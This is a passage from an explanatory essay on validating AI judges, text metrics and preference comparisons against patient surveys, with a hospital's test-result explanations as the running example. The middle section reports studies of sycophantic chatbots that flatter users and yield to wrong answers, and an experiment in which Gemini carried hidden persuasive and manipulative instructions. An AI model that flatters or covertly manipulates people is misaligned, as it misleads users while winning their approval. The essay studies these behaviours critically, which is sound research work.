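Accuracy is also a different target from public opinion, because a benchmark has an answer key, while whether an explanation is clear to patients depends on the patients. Even if a judge ranked all 27 models perfectly on school mathematics, that would give the developer no reason to trust its verdict on which kidney-test explanation people understand, so someone would still have to ask them.

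### Three volunteers and 292 verdicts

As is common in research on language models, Yoon and colleagues recruited three volunteers experienced in annotating text, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese. Each volunteer compared about 100 pairs in their native language without seeing the verdicts of the judge, GPT-5-mini. The researchers left out a few pairs as ambiguous.

| | English | Korean | Chinese |
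|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Volunteer and judge gave the same verdict | 77.6% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Pairs where both named a winner | 57 | 74 | 67 |
| Same winner in those pairs | 93.0% | 87.8% | 89.6% |

Kappa here is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For English, chance would produce about 35% agreement, so kappa is (0.776 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347), or 0.66.

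These results are good evidence that the judge does better than chance. When it and an experienced annotator both pick a winner, they usually pick the same one, and nothing suggests that the judge fails in Korean or Chinese.

However, the 88% to 93% agreement covers only 198 of the 292 pairs. In the other 94, at least one side called a tie, and the two sides agreed in only half of them. Yoon and colleagues describe the remaining 47 as cases where both sides agreed on the direction but not on whether the gap was large enough to count. A tie has no direction, so the verdicts can't show that the sides agreed on one. Leaving out ties also leaves only 57 English pairs, of which 53 matched, so the true English rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%.

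One volunteer per language is too few to show how much another Korean speaker would have agreed with the judge or the first volunteer. Adding more pairs wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same person's preferences more precisely. Formal tests of whether a model can replace annotators need several people to judge each item. An experienced annotator who volunteers for a study may also judge answers differently from the people who use the models.

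The study's main finding is a difference between languages, which the agreement rates don't directly test. In Korean, the volunteer and the judge chose opposite winners in 9 pairs, and in another 14 only one of them called a tie. If all these disagreements leaned the same way, the judge's win rate would differ from the volunteer's by (9 + 7) / 98, or about 16 points, counting a tie as half a win. The reported gap between Korean and English was 12 points for Qwen2.5 and 20 for Gemma 3. The disagreements probably don't all lean one way, but the published figures don't show how much they lean. Yoon and colleagues could have shown this for these pairs by reporting the volunteers' win rates next to the judge's.

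They did run other useful checks. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave win rates within 2.5 points of the first judge's in each language and overall. Translating the answers back into English before judging changed the average win rate by less than a point. These checks make it unlikely that the finding depends on using one particular judge or on judging in Korean. They are weaker evidence about people's preferences, because two models from one company may well favour the same kinds of answers.

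### What similarity to a reference misses

Most text metrics depend on one reference text, which is a more basic problem than bias. Suppose the doctor who writes the reference for the kidney test produces two careful paragraphs. Version B will share more words with it than version A can in three sentences, so B will score higher even if every patient finds A clearer. If the doctor wrote a three-sentence reference instead, A would probably score higher, even though patients' opinions would be the same.

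Metrics that compare meanings instead of words reduce this problem, but a text can be faithful to the reference and still be tiring to read. Researchers usually check a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings of the same texts. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) reports such correlations for many metrics, and the table shows one common setting of each. The metric chrF counts shared sequences of characters instead of words.

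| Metric | Answers to reading questions | News summaries | English-to-Czech translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| chrF | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| BLEURT | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| COMET | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

No metric is best on all three tasks. COMET, which was built for translation, does best on translation but worst on summaries. Czech translation may be especially difficult to evaluate because the competing systems are all good, which leaves less variation for a metric to detect.

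The high figures for summaries are less encouraging than they look, because the human score in that dataset counts how many of the reference's facts appear in the summary. That score therefore also measures similarity to a reference, and nobody asked readers whether they liked the summary or found it clear.

Metrics can also fail for technical reasons. On Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, the correlation for ROUGE was about zero because the standard software discards most Cyrillic characters.

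Eigler and colleagues propose a way to check metrics without collecting new human ratings. They have a language model damage reference texts to six known degrees, from a harmless paraphrase to a confident falsehood, then test whether a metric's scores fall as the damage increases. For question answering in Czech and Slovak, this ranked the metrics much as human ratings did, with correlations of up to 0.96. For English-to-Czech translation, the correlation stayed below 0.5. The damage is mostly to facts, so a metric that passes the test may still miss differences in clarity.

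Metrics usually correlate much more strongly with human ratings for whole systems than for single texts, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose human ratings of single texts have a standard deviation of 1, and a metric's score is the rating plus random error with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation for single texts is 1 / √5, or 0.45. Averaging 1,000 texts from each system reduces the error's standard deviation to about 0.06. If the systems' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between average scores and average ratings is about 0.95.

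This fits the correlations above 0.9 that Eigler and colleagues cite from a 2022 evaluation of learned metrics on translation between well-resourced languages. That figure predates most current models. Applying it to the developer's two versions would also be risky, because the calculation assumes that the metric's errors don't depend on which system wrote the text, and they do if the reference resembles B.

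### A metric tested on 294 people

Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*, studied software that adds random noise while rewriting a text so that the result reveals less about its author. The noise often makes the text hard to read. They measured how acceptable a rewritten text was by combining six existing metrics of faithfulness to the original, fluency and readability, then checked the combined metric against people's choices.

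One study generated 50 rewrites of each of 1,080 questions and selected three of them: the one with the highest combined score, one with a middle score and one with a lower score. 294 people recruited through Prolific saw the original question with the three rewrites and picked the most acceptable rewrite. They chose the highest-scoring rewrite 48.7% of the time, the middle one 28.8% and the lowest 22.5%. Random choice would give 33% each.

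The combined metric therefore contains information about people's choices, and with more than 4,000 answers the pattern is unlikely to be luck. But people rejected the text that the metric rated best slightly more often than they chose it. The difference in scores between chosen and rejected texts was also a small effect by the usual standards (r = 0.108). Meisenbacher and colleagues' conclusion that the metric mirrors human perceptions accurately, though not absolutely, seems too generous.

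Part of the mismatch arises because participants were told to consider how private each rewrite was, but the combined metric has no component for privacy. Participants also disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When people differ this much, no single score can predict most of their choices, although a good one could still predict the share of people who choose each rewrite.

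The researchers gave the same task to five AI judges. GPT-4o mini chose the option the metric scored highest 61.0% of the time and Kimi 2.5 59.0%, both well above the human figure, while Llama 70B was below it at 40.6%. A developer who checked this metric against GPT-4o mini instead of people would overestimate how well it works, so agreement between an AI judge and a text metric is weak evidence that either one matches the survey.

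Text length was a problem here too. In a later experiment, a simple clean-up step cut texts to 61% of their original length on average, and the combined metric often scored the results higher than those from the researchers' own method. Meisenbacher and colleagues attribute this largely to a bias towards short texts. If they are right, a metric like theirs could favour version A for being short while an AI judge favours version B for being long, and the developer could not learn from either result which version patients find clearer.

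## Survey outcomes that a choice between texts can miss

Suppose the developer has followed all the advice so far. A random sample of adult patients compares the two explanations of the kidney test, half seeing version A first, and 60% find A clearer. Two weeks after sending out results, the hospital surveys its patients and asks, "Did you know what to do next?" Only version B explains the next steps, so patients who received A may be less likely to say yes, even though most of the sample found it clearer.

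The comparison correctly measured which text patients find clearer on sight, but the survey was about something that happened later. Survey respondents often report whether they were satisfied after using a product, whether they trust it, what they understood, whether they changed their minds, how they feel and what they did. A choice between texts predicts some of these answers much better than others.

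### Errors and confident wording

Readers can easily miss inaccuracies, because a false sentence can read as well as a true one. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much errors affect people's overall opinion of a text. Crowdworkers rated the quality of 900 texts, most of them by language models, from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it far less, as did changing information given in the request.

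In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to sound either assertive or unsure, and checked some of the texts for errors themselves. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the unsure texts than in ordinary ones, but crowdworkers reported more. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68), though this may be partly because people describe any good answer as assertive.

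The crowdworkers rated the texts rather than choosing between them, although they saw two at a time. The models date from 2023, and the researchers used their own checks as the standard of truth. Still, choosing the better of two texts gives people no more reason to check facts than rating them does, so comparisons probably have the same weakness.

Newer work suggests the same when the user is the one who is mistaken. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one of them more sycophantic (inclined to agree with users and flatter them) than the other. One participant wrongly believed that a predictive model couldn't be overfitting (matching its training data too closely to work on new data) because it used only six features. When the less sycophantic chatbot said that overfitting was the problem, the participant didn't accept this and rated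 the chatbot's reliability as low. Overall, participants seemed largely unaware of how sycophancy affected the chatbots' answers, although they credited the less sycophantic one with more alternative ideas.

### Flattering assistants

Flattery is a good test of whether approval predicts other outcomes, because researchers can vary how much a chatbot agrees with people and then measure both approval and those outcomes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that endorsed users' actions either about as often as commercial models do or less often.

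People rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher in quality on a 7-point scale. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But they felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

Some of these people may have been in the right and had no need to apologise. A companion experiment largely avoids this problem by having 804 people imagine themselves in written conflicts where online readers had agreed that the person was at fault. Compared with people who read a critical reply, those who read a sycophantic one felt 2.07 points more in the right and were 1.34 points less willing to make amends, but rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher. A survey about answer quality would therefore have favoured the reply that left people with a worse understanding of their own conduct.

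Cheng and colleagues measured all of this straight after a single exchange. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, also studied what happens over several weeks. They built one chatbot that affirmed users' views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. In one study, 500 people talked briefly with all three about a personal problem and chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. The affirming chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

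In a separate three-week trial, 1,364 people had 12 sessions with one of the chatbots or, in a control group, none. People with the affirming chatbot found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, but reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. Their average was 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70, a small effect (d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person from the affirming group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The groups reported similar amounts of time with other people and similar emotional wellbeing.

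A company that went by people's choices would release the affirming chatbot, while a survey about users' social lives would slightly favour the neutral one. The trial doesn't show that the affirming chatbot made anyone's social life less satisfying than it would have been without a chatbot, because the control group didn't answer the weekly questions about social life. The researchers also picked conversation topics where uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

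Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. The researchers first tested the versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

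They then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. On 5-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. With every version, people changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions.

The policy questions had no correct answers, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong ones. The accuracy-first version may also simply have sounded colder. The gap in approval still seems to be a poor guide to how useful a version is for other work. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and an AI grader gave the final emails nearly the same average score whichever version people had used.

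Flattery doesn't always win approval, though. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then had no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot brought choices together less, and people also found it less useful and less enjoyable, so approval and outcome moved in the same direction here.

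These results are compatible if people like ordinary amounts of flattery but not much more. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with one whose replies they had stripped of validating language. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a model whose replies already contained plenty. Naveed and Fain's results fit this explanation too, because people didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one. The danger is probably greatest when a developer compares an ordinary assistant with a franker one, because users may reject the franker one for its manner even if its advice is better. Training on such choices can then reward flattery.

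### Judging a message persuasive and being persuaded

Persuasion is the best-studied case of this problem, because researchers can ask people their views before and after they read a message. Suppose the hospital has drafted two letters encouraging patients with a borderline kidney result to book a repeat test. It could show patients both letters and ask which is more convincing. Or it could give each patient one letter at random and ask, before and after they read it, "How likely are you to book the test?" on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average rises from 50 to 58 with letter A and from 50 to 62 with letter B, then B's advantage is 12 − 8, or 4 points.

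Communication researchers distinguish a message's perceived effectiveness, which is how convincing people think it is, from its actual effectiveness, which is the change it causes. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had measured both kinds of effectiveness. The message that people judged more effective was actually more effective in 58% of cases. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from barely better than chance to nearly two in three, which makes these judgements a weak basis for choosing a letter.

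Researchers who defend judgements of a message's effectiveness often cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007). It reviewed 40 cases and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and its apparent effect on them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns differences between people rather than between messages.

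| | How convincing each patient found the letter (1–7) | How likely each patient then was to book (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) | 2, 4, 6 (average 4) |
| Letter B | 2, 4, 6 (average 4) | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) |

The two answers have a correlation of 0.83 across the six patients. Yet on average, patients found letter A more convincing but were more likely to book after reading letter B. The correlation could arise if patients who already meant to book tend to approve of any letter that tells them to. Researchers have to compare averages across many letters to find out whether opinions of letters predict their effects. When O'Keefe did this across 35 studies, the average correlation was about −0.05, which is effectively zero.

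Asking people about their own attitudes and intentions after they read a message works much better than asking them which message would persuade people. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) reviews 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of the variations was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So the hospital may be able to choose a letter by asking each group how likely they are to book, instead of waiting to count bookings.

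Recent experiments with chatbots also measure changes in opinion directly. In Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues' *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A control group then read cards arguing for one side. Everyone else talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of them, the instructions also included using manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards people gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

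On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed opinions more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but neither had a detectable effect on donations.

Counting manipulative tactics didn't predict the outcome well either. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the chatbot's messages contained such a tactic with instructions to use them and 8.8% without, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. The instructions did affect some outcomes on other topics. For example, the manipulative version changed more people's minds about supplements.

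If people liked the manipulative version less, a comparison might have screened it out, but Akbulut and colleagues' main results report people's impressions of the chatbot only by topic. People found it least helpful and least knowledgeable on health, where it was also least persuasive. Three topics are too few to tell whether approval rises with persuasiveness, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, which made the chatbot look weaker.

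Akbulut and colleagues also summarise two large 2025 studies of political persuasion by AI, led by Kobi Hackenburg and Hause Lin. Both found that the chatbots persuaded people largely by supplying facts and evidence. A letter full of facts may be harder to read than a short one, so patients could find it less clear but still be more likely to act on it.

### When the reader's opinion is close to the outcome

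None of this is a reason to distrust comparisons of clarity, tone or style. If the hospital asks patients "How clear was this explanation?", it wants their own judgement. That judgement may still depend on whether they see one text or two, but no later event could show that a patient was wrong about having found the text clear. Testing whether the patient understood it correctly requires a separate question, such as "What does your result mean?"

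Approval can also go along with better results. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people use either a friendly or a terse version of a chatbot to find an embassy on a map. Both versions gave the same route. People with the friendly version were more satisfied with the conversation, scoring it 101.9 compared with 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133 (d = 0.36). They also found the embassy more often (76% compared with 62%). The friendly version repeated its instructions when people seemed confused, which may explain part of its success.

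Another 158 people followed plain written directions without a chatbot and did better than either group. A comparison between the two chatbots would have shown which was better, but not that written directions worked better than both.

The same experiment shows why survey answers don't always match behaviour. People rated both versions similarly when asked whether the chatbot had helped them to solve the task effectively, despite the 14-point difference in success. Nobody had told them whether they had found the right building. If the hospital wants to know whether patients book repeat tests, its appointment records are better evidence than a comparison or a survey.

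Studies of health coaching would be especially relevant to the developer, but the evidence so far is limited. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tested exercise-coaching chatbots with three levels of empathy. Each participant used all three over six weeks and reported their own step counts. On average, people rated the least empathetic chatbot's advice as slightly more useful than the most empathetic one's (4.06 against 3.87 out of 5), but they walked slightly less while using the least empathetic chatbot (4,741 steps a day against 4,885).

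Neither difference was statistically significant, though together they look like another split between approval and behaviour. The analysis covers only 13 of the 33 people who started. Intention to follow the advice rose 0.011 points a day faster with the most empathetic chatbot (p = 0.031), but the researchers tested many measures, so one or two such results could easily be chance. The study is a good reason to run a larger trial, but not to choose a more empathetic coach.

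### Checking the likely failures first

Before relying on a comparison, the developer should name the survey outcome, list the ways a text could win the comparison and still do badly on that outcome, and check those cases first. For test results, the list might look like this.

| Outcome | How an explanation could win and still fail | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | It reads easily but leaves out what an abnormal value means | Abnormal results: ask patients what their result means |
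| Trust in the hospital | It sounds certain about a result that later changes | Borderline results: ask again after the second test |
| Satisfaction after use | It seems complete, but patients have to phone the clinic | Results that need follow-up: ask two weeks later |
| Worry | Its extra detail looks thorough but alarms people at home | Slightly unusual but harmless results: ask a few days later |
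| Booking a repeat test | It is so reassuring that patients don't book | Results that call for a repeat: count the bookings |

Many of these cases are uncommon, so a random check would mostly miss them. If 30 of 200 test results call for a repeat test, a random selection of 20 would include only about three. The developer should start with the 30, show some patients version A and others version B, and ask what they would do next. Their answers won't show how often A fails overall, because the developer picked the cases where failure was most likely. But if A's readers do as well as B's even on these cases, the comparison has passed a demanding test.

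The developer can also add a confident false statement to the explanation that patients usually choose for a made-up test result, and see whether they still choose it. If most of them do, winning the comparison is no evidence of accuracy, and someone with medical training has to check the facts separately. The developer should tell participants about the error afterwards.

Sometimes a more specific question is enough. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than chatbots designed not to be (d = 2.32). The difference was almost as large for questions about uncritical agreement alone (d = 2.17). So people who prefer a flattering answer can still notice the flattery when asked about it, at least when it is this obvious. The developer could add a question such as "Did this explanation play down anything you should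 worry about?" to the comparison. That would help with tone and some omissions, but patients can't report a wrong normal range if they don't know the right one.

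## Designing a study to validate a substitute

Suppose the developer plans to revise the test-result explanations every few weeks and wants an AI judge to decide which revisions to release. The developer should first check the judge against patients' answers, and how to do that depends on what the judge must get right.

### Four claims about one judge

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when automatic scores can replace live tests of a product, and separates four claims that developers often confuse. The same claims arise when scores replace a survey.

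| Claim | What it means for the developer's judge | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on single outputs | The judge picks the explanation that a patient would pick | Verdicts from the judge and from patients on the same pairs |
| Agreement on the ranking of systems | The judge puts different assistants in the same order as a patient survey would | Both measures for many systems |
| A link within individual users | A patient's score on the substitute accounts for the version's whole effect on that patient's survey answer | Both measures for the same patients |
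| Trial-level surrogacy | The change in the judge's score after a revision predicts the change in patients' average survey answer | Changes in both measures for many past revisions |

Most validation studies check whether the substitute agrees with human judgements on single outputs or on rankings. The developer needs trial-level surrogacy, meaning that a change's effect on the substitute predicts its effect on patients' answers, because every decision will be about whether a change to the text improves those answers.

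An example adapted from one of Schultzberg's proofs shows how a link within individuals can hold while trial-level surrogacy fails. The substitute is each patient's clarity rating straight after reading. The survey outcome is the rating the same patient gives two weeks later of how well they knew what to do next. The developer has tested four revisions, each time randomly assigning patients to the old text or the new one.

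| Revision | Change in average clarity | Change in later rating per extra point of clarity | Change in average later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

In each test, clarity accounts for the revision's whole effect on the later rating, so once an analyst knows a patient's clarity rating, knowing which version the patient read doesn't help predict the later rating. The negative slopes could arise if patients who found a text very clear put it away without checking the details. But the rise in clarity doesn't help the developer choose a revision, because one of the two revisions that raised clarity by one point lowered the later rating, and so did one of the two that raised clarity by two points.

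The reverse can also happen. Suppose every revision changes the average clarity rating and the average later rating by the same amount, but clarity ratings are unrelated to later ratings among patients who read the same version. The change in average clarity then perfectly predicts the change in the average later rating, even though an individual's clarity rating can't account for the effect of the version.

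A judge that agrees well with people on single outputs may still measure changes incorrectly. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones. If a revision raises the true share of clear explanations from 63% to 65%, the share that the judge passes should rise by 1.7 points. But if the judge passes only 87% of clear explanations written in the new style, that share falls by 0.25 points, even though the judge is still right about 92% of the time on the old version and 90% on the new one.

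### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

Medicine has faced this problem for decades, because drug trials often track something quicker to measure than the outcome that matters, such as tumour growth instead of survival. Researchers call the quicker measure a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal criteria for a valid one. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, used relapses in the first year as a surrogate for worsening disability at two years. It puts the criteria as four conditions:

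1. The treatment significantly improves the outcome.
2. The treatment significantly improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are significantly correlated.
4. After the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment no longer has a significant effect on the outcome.

A small trial can meet the last condition by accident, since small trials often miss real effects. Read strictly, the condition requires the surrogate to account for all of the treatment's effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes this standard as very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, guidance for medical researchers, describes the criteria as important concepts but of limited use in practice.

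A treatment can improve a surrogate but make the outcome worse, even when a better surrogate goes along with a better outcome. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. People with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug reduced the arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. In later trials, the drug was associated with more cardiac deaths.

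The paradox has three known causes, and each could affect the developer's clarity ratings. First, a revision might do harm in a way unrelated to clarity, for example by dropping the clinic's phone number to shorten the text. Second, some other factor might influence both measures. Patients with medical training may find any text clearer and also know what to do next, which would create a correlation even if clarity helped nobody. Third, the revision might affect different patients on each measure, reading better to people who already knew what to do and confusing some who didn't.

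Randomly assigning the versions doesn't remove the problem of outside factors, because patients rate clarity after reading. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele therefore concluded that the best protection is to study many trials. Marc Buyse and colleagues had proposed a measure for this purpose in 2000, the trial-level R². It is the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome that is explained by their effects on the surrogate.

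A high R² isn't enough to rule out the paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues illustrate that the two effects can be strongly correlated and still often have opposite signs if the average effect on the outcome is close to zero. Even weakly correlated effects rarely have opposite signs if both are large and positive on average. Most revisions to a text that already works have small effects, so the developer is at greater risk of the paradox.

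### Setting the margin and collecting the data

Before collecting any data, the developer should write down the claim, the survey question and the largest tolerable error, or margin. For example, the claim might be that the judge's win rate for a new version will be within 5 percentage points of the patients' win rate. The margin should depend on the decision the results will inform. If the developer would release a version that wins 55% of comparisons but not one that wins 50%, a 5-point error is enough to change which version patients receive. Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes it too easy to pick one that the judge happens to meet.

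The texts should be a random sample of the explanations the hospital will send, and the people should be a sample of its adult patients. Rare but important results, such as those that call for a repeat test, need their own extra sample. The developer can weight these cases down to their true share when estimating overall agreement.

Patients shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and the developer shouldn't use the patients' answers from this study to adjust the judge's prompt. Patients and the judge must assess the same texts to measure agreement on single outputs, but separate samples of texts are better for measuring whether changes in one set of ratings predict changes in the other. With a shared sample, if the new version's texts happened to cover simpler test results, both the judge's scores and the patients' ratings could rise for that reason alone, which would look like a real relationship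 between them. In Schultzberg's simulations, where the true squared correlation between the changes was 0.60, a correlation of 0.3 between the measurement errors raised the estimate to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98.

At least two patients, and preferably three or more, should judge each pair so that researchers can measure how often patients disagree. Asking some patients the same question twice shows how much of that disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

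### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest statistic is the share of pairs on which the judge and a patient give the same verdict, but it can be high even for a useless judge. If patients choose B in 90 of 100 pairs, a judge that always chooses B agrees with them 90% of the time. Chance alone would also produce 90% agreement here, so this judge's kappa is 0.

No level of kappa is good enough for every purpose. A judge that agrees with a patient on 66% of pairs may be about as good as another patient if two patients agree on only 68%, but it would be poor if they agreed on 95%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) similarly objects that accuracy and correlation have no standard threshold at which a judge can replace people.

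For rankings of systems, Kendall's tau is

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five systems form ten pairs. If the judge and the survey agree on the order of nine pairs, tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. A random ranking would do at least this well about 4% of the time. With only versions A and B, tau must be 1 or −1, so a study of two versions can't validate a judge's rankings. Even a tau of 0.8 is not very reassuring if the judge reverses the two best systems, since the developer has to choose between them.

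### Testing for equivalence

Finding no significant difference between a judge and people does not show that the two are interchangeable, because a study that is too small will rarely find a difference. Many studies make this inference, and the last of Prentice's conditions has the same weakness. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is larger than the margin unless there is enough evidence against this. The usual form, two one-sided tests, checks separately that the difference is above the lower margin and below the upper one. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margins.

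Suppose two patients and the judge each compare the same pairs of explanations. The second patient agrees with the first on 68% of pairs, and the judge agrees with the first on 66%, so the difference is −2 points. The developer has set a margin of 5 points either way. On 14% of pairs only the judge matches the first patient, and on 16% only the second patient does. The judge and the second patient therefore differ in correctness, measured against the first patient, on 30% of pairs. With n pairs, the standard error of the difference is

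√((0.30 − 0.02²) / n)

| Pairs | Standard error | 90% interval for the difference | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | −4.8 to +0.8 | Yes |
| 200 | 3.9 points | −8.4 to +4.4 | No |

Both intervals include zero, so neither study would show a significant difference. Only the larger study supports the claim that the judge is within 5 points of another patient.

The developer should plan for more than 1,000 pairs. If the true difference is 2 points, a study of 1,000 pairs would pass only slightly more than half the time, and an 80% chance of passing would require about 2,100. The formula also requires the pairs to be independent. If each patient judges 50 pairs, one unusual patient affects all 50, and the interval will be too narrow unless the analysis accounts for this.

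A non-inferiority test checks only the lower margin, so a judge can pass even if it agrees with people more often than people agree with one another. Whether that is desirable depends on what the developer wants to know.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a non-inferiority test to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It works as follows.

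1. At least three people label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as this person, and what share gave the same label as the model.
3. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
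4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests, which controls the expected proportion of false wins.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three patients and the judge each compare the same 100 pairs. Against the first patient, the judge does better on 15 pairs, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge therefore does at least as well as the patient on 80% of pairs, and the patient does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The judge doesn't win against this patient with a margin of ε = 0.1 (p = 0.20), but it does with ε = 0.2 (p = 0.007). If the other two patients give similar results, the judge fails the test with the smaller margin and passes with the larger one.

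Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε to 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, partly because replacing experts saves more money. A wrong verdict about medical information does the same harm however much the experts cost, although cost is a reasonable consideration in a research project. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The developer should therefore fix ε in advance and report it with the result.

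None of the six models tested passed on comparisons of MT-Bench conversations, even with ε = 0.2. The best, GPT-4o, matched the majority verdict 68% of the time. Only about two experts had judged each conversation pair, so setting one aside often left just one opinion to match. The models are also about two years old.

The test can overrate a model when one label dominates. In SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 out of 5 for consistency with the article. Mistral 7B, a small open model that also gave mostly 5s, did at least as well as the left-out expert on consistency 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for other models. But its scores correlated only weakly with the experts' scores across the whole dataset (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rarer labels more weight in such cases.

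### When different patients judge different texts

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many items, but in a survey each patient might judge only one or two pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three people's labels for each, then replaces one of the three labels with the model's. It compares Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, between the all-human labels and the mixed ones.

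By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the all-human alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed labels may score as low as 0.56. The model passes if the drop in alpha is reliably smaller than the margin.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. The dataset made more difference than the model, so a good result on one survey question is weak evidence about another. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about persuasion. On the persuasion set, replacing one label in three with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.06.

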